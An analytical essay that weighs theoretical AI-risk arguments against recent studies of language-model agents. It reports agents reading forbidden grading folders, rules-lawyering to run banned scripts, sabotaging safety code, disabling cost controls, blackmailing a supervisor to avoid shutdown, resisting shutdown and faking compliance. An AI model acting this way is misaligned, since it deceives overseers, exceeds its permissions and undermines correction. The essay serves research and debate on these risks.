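Alex Turner had argued more fully against the idea of reward-seeking AI in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In his example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to do that, such as recognizing trash and grabbing it. If the robot later works out what the button does, it could press the button itself, but that would only train it to press buttons, so a robot that cares about putting trash away has a reason not to.

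One reply is that training selects agents that earn a lot of reward. Turner answered that training selects just as strongly for everything that correlates with reward. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few make this their main aim in life.

Turner's argument covers policy-gradient methods such as PPO. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the essayist Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. MuZero is a plausible example, because it predicts rewards and searches for the actions that bring the most reward.

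Turner also wrote that he had not yet analyzed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model. This gap is important because the robot starts with no information about rewards, whereas a language model has already been trained on text about reinforcement learning and about machines that seize the button. If reasoning about reward helps the model score well, training can strengthen that tendency too.

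*Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* attacked one reason for expecting scheming, also called deceptive alignment. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had argued that a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since most such goals give it a reason to behave well during training. A model that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to do equally well, so there are more possible schemers and, other things being equal, training should be more likely to produce one.

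Turner replied, quoting Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, that the same reasoning would rule out learning. A network trained on 90 of the 100 sums of two single digits could fill in the other ten in about 6 trillion ways, since each has 19 conceivable answers, from 0 to 18. Only one of those ways is entirely correct. If counting were a reliable guide, networks would never learn to add, yet they do. This removes a reason to expect scheming, but it doesn't show that scheming is unlikely.

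Turner was writing about pretraining followed by a little RLHF. In the comments, a reader asked about training a model for an extremely long time on outcomes in varied environments. Turner conceded that this might be dangerous, since a model trained to act as an agent may well become one, perhaps with far-reaching goals. Laboratories have since moved much closer to this kind of training.

### The argument rebuilt for pretrained models

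Ngo, Chan and Mindermann tried to restate the risk without relying on an idealized maximizer. They assumed that a laboratory would pretrain a large model and then use human feedback to train it on many computer tasks. Their argument has three stages:

1. The model exploits flaws in its rewards, and learns to do so only where nobody will notice.
2. It acquires goals that conflict with what people want.
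3. It pursues those goals by gaining resources and influence and by avoiding shutdown.

In one experiment, researchers used human feedback to train a robot claw to grab a ball. The reward was flawed, and the claw learned to place itself between the ball and the camera, which looked like a grasp to the people judging it. People can catch a trick like this once they know about it, but a model that understands how people supervise it might choose tricks they can't catch and therefore can't penalize. GPT-4 already answered 85% of a set of questions about its own design and training correctly.

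The second stage relies on a rule of thumb that training tends to produce goals that correlate with reward. If supervisors sometimes prefer a convincing falsehood to an unconvincing truth, a model that aims to convince gets more reward than one that aims to be honest. A model can have this goal without caring about the reward signal, so *Reward is not the optimization target* doesn't refute this version of the argument.

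The argument is weakest on how far the model's goal extends. A data center would be of little use to a model whose only goal is to convince the person it is talking to. Ngo and colleagues expect goals to broaden as models generalize to longer and more ambitious tasks, but this is a conjecture, and they acknowledge that a model may learn good goals that restrain its bad ones.

### Safe because they imitate

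*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023) accepts that language models were safe but argues that this should not reassure anyone. According to the essay, the dangerous systems are those that can plot in secret and steer the world toward their goals, as people can. Language models lacked this ability, and for the same reason they would never invent whole new fields of science. A laboratory that overcame this limit would also make its models unsafe, perhaps without noticing.

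Systems built on language models have since proved theorems, which suggests that the essay underestimated language models. But those systems had also been through a second stage of training, and the essay called language models safe only as long as the training setup stayed the same. One reader objected that a model might become very capable while doing its serious planning in written reasoning that people could monitor, and put the chance of this at about 15% for AI that can automate research.

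Byrnes has a more detailed explanation of why language models seem nice. He thinks they get nearly all their ability from imitation, and illustrates this with guesses about how likely a network is to produce a difficult proof. The probability might be 10⁻⁵⁰ with random weights, 0.1% after pretraining, and 30% after the network has also learned from checked answers. In bits, pretraining contributes about 156 (log₂ 10⁴⁷) and the later training about 8 (log₂ 300).

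People who act kindly in ordinary text usually go on being kind, so a network that imitates them does too. RLHF favors nice behavior, whether the niceness is lasting or would end at the first good opportunity. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then favors success by any means, and Byrnes expects it to gradually weaken the lasting niceness.

Byrnes is more worried about a future agent that doesn't imitate people and has more in common with MuZero than with a language model. If it watches a man queue for ice cream, it learns how to get ice cream but doesn't come to want to queue. He expects such an agent to treat people as a resource unless someone designs a reward that makes it value kindness for its own sake, which he considers an unsolved problem.

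Byrnes has raised the same objection to Silver and Sutton's era of experience. If their health assistant got its reward from a sleep tracker and was a strong planner, it might discover that tampering with the tracker is easier than improving the user's sleep. Nobody has built an agent of this kind that is capable enough to test his prediction, and the behavior of language models can't settle whether he is right.

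### Cheating on code

There is much better evidence about language models trained with rewards. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, took 89 programming and other terminal tasks and added a folder to each with the correct solution and the tests used for grading. Software recorded every time an agent opened these files. The table shows how often agents did so:

| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Told not to read the folder |
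|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

In one run, GLM-5.2 ran the scripts in the forbidden folder and reasoned that the instruction only prohibited reading them.

The first column is weak evidence of cheating. Roth and colleagues describe a note in the folder as telling agents not to explore it, but the note only explains what the files are for. After one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them. The runs with warnings are stronger evidence.

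Other tests give very different rates. Four of these models cheated on 78% to 100% of tasks in ImpossibleBench, where a program can pass only by violating its instructions, but on at most 2% in EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 cheated most among the four in Roth and colleagues' test and least on ImpossibleBench, so a model's rate on one test is a poor guide to its rate on another. The trend isn't always upward either, as *EvilGenie* (2025) found that Anthropic's newer reasoning models cheated less than its older ones.

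None of these tests shows that reinforcement learning caused the cheating. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which studied the training itself, reports that closing the known loopholes beforehand was not enough, because agents can find new ones as they improve. The researchers added a monitor that inspects each attempt and corrects the reward if the agent seems to have taken a shortcut.

Nearly all of this resembles the boat that circled for points. There is much less evidence of agents taking control of their reward. In 2024, Anthropic trained a model on a series of increasingly serious loopholes, and the model then rewrote its own reward function in well under 1% of trials.

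In November 2025, Anthropic published a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues that tested whether learning to cheat changes a model in other ways. The researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on tasks where those methods worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in unrelated situations. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. When the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehavior disappeared.

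The study supports both sides. A flawed reward led to harmful behavior that nobody had rewarded, as Ngo and colleagues had feared. But the effect of permitting the cheating suggests that the harm depended on what cheating implied about the character the model was playing, which fits the simulator view. Anthropic had supplied the documents and chosen tasks with known loopholes, so the study shows that such a change is possible but doesn't show how common it is.

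*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses a similar design with four small open models. A checker with loopholes provides the reward during training, and a strict checker only audits the results. If 60% of programs pass the checker with loopholes and 35% pass the strict one, the 25-point gap indicates cheating.

In 2026, AI companies also disclosed that agents had left their test environments and broken into outside systems.

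### Breaking rules to finish a task

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models for the instrumental behavior that Bostrom had predicted. In one of its seven tasks, a cost-control system is about to end a training run, and the agent can either save its work and request more time or disable the control. The models took shortcuts of this kind in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models took them in about 17% of their runs, and the other eight in about 2%.

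Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling agents that success was critical had no comparable effect. The agents mostly broke rules when they had no other way to finish. The 5.1% also covers the two of eight versions of each task that permitted the shortcut, so it is not purely a rate of disobedience.

In an earlier Anthropic experiment, described in Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a Claude 4 model could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he canceled the shutdown. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the samples where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that the situation was a test.

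Tests may underestimate the danger, because a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested. However, the researchers didn't randomly assign the model's beliefs about whether a scene was real, so whatever led it to call a scene real may also have made blackmail more likely.

### Agents told to stop

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, ran over 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Each model worked through math problems until it learned that requesting the next problem would shut it down. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when they were not instructed to allow it. Adding that instruction reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

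Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models didn't know which instruction mattered more. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they varied the instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted how often it immediately complied:

| What the model knew beforehand | Complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing about a shutdown | 7% |
| It might receive a shutdown message and had to comply | 84% |
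| Shutdown took priority over everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it | 100% |

It also complied every time when the shutdown came after it had submitted its answers. Google DeepMind concluded that the experiment provided little evidence of a survival drive. Schlatter's team had not claimed to find one, and both teams think the models were mostly trying to finish the task.

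They still disagree with some critics about what to call this. One reader argued that instrumental convergence predicts this behavior, because shutdown is bad for almost any unfinished task and the model merely gives clear instructions more weight. A reply distinguished this narrow reasoning about the current task from a general tendency, learned through reinforcement learning, to stay switched on. The experiment supports the narrow explanation but can't rule out the general one.

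In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted requests to stop into recordings of programming work. In 63,000 tests of seven models, the agents failed to comply 0.8% to 3.6% of the time, depending on the source of the recordings. Some agents confirmed that the request came from their authorized operator but still put off stopping, for example to submit a finished fix.

Much of the remaining resistance may be reasonable caution, since an attacker can easily disable an agent that obeys every message telling it to stop. Claude Fable 5's rate of resistance on one set of tasks rose from 0% to 23% when the agents had no way to check who was asking. But it stopped for only one of 32 fake requests hidden in files, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely ignored real requests, stopped for 26.

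Zhang and colleagues had a simulated person ask each agent to make a decision about itself, such as accepting deletion or handing its work to a replacement. The agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of tests, ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 43% of the self-preservation cases, the agent appeared to comply in conversation but never took the step it had promised or claimed. Agents blocked what the person needed in 24% of tests when threatened with deletion and in 12% when threatened only with restrictions.

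This last result is harder to explain by unclear instructions alone. But Zhang and colleagues built their scenarios to put agents under pressure, and they counted open objections and delays as self-preservation, so their rate isn't comparable with that of Biyani and colleagues.

### The old premises now

Pretraining weakened the premise that a general AI will maximize an objective, since a network can become very general by predicting text. Subsequent reinforcement learning partly restores that premise. An agent trained extensively with rewards for finishing tasks acts much more like something that pursues goals, and it sometimes prioritizes the task over an instruction, though so far the goal is usually the task at hand.

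The premise that the objective will be slightly wrong has changed less. Models now misunderstand requests much less often, but they still learn from checkers with loopholes that nobody has found yet.

The argument from instrumental convergence never depended on the training method, so language models don't change it. Thorstad objects that an agent may have several goals, including respect for people's wishes, and that a catastrophe would defeat many of them. The argument therefore needs a large goal that outweighs the others. Training might produce such a goal by accident, or a user could ask for one. Turner rejects most of the traditional case for AI risk, but he worries about people giving agents large-scale projects.

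Language models now show mild resistance to correction, which clear instructions greatly reduce. Thorstad points out that the math experiment involved no significant harm, so it is weak evidence about how agents would act in a catastrophe. The prediction that an agent will seize its reward channel has lost the most support, at least for language models. The evidence so far neither establishes deceptive alignment nor rules it out.

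Better experiments could distinguish between the remaining positions. To test Turner's view, researchers could offer a trained agent a choice between reward without finishing the task and finishing the task without reward. If the agent reliably took the reward across many kinds of task, without being instructed to seek it, that would be strong evidence against his view.

To test Byrnes's claim about the second stage, a laboratory could give copies of one pretrained model different amounts of reinforcement learning, using some checkers that are reliable and some that the model can fool. If honesty declined even with reliable checkers, selecting for success would itself be the problem, but if it declined only with the others, better checkers would be the remedy. It would count against the simulator view if a model kept the same goal across unrelated prompts and characters, or if an agent resisted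 shutdown after finishing its work.

Testing his prediction about agents that never imitate people requires a different kind of system. If Silver's company trains a capable agent without human data, researchers could check whether it treats people as predicted.
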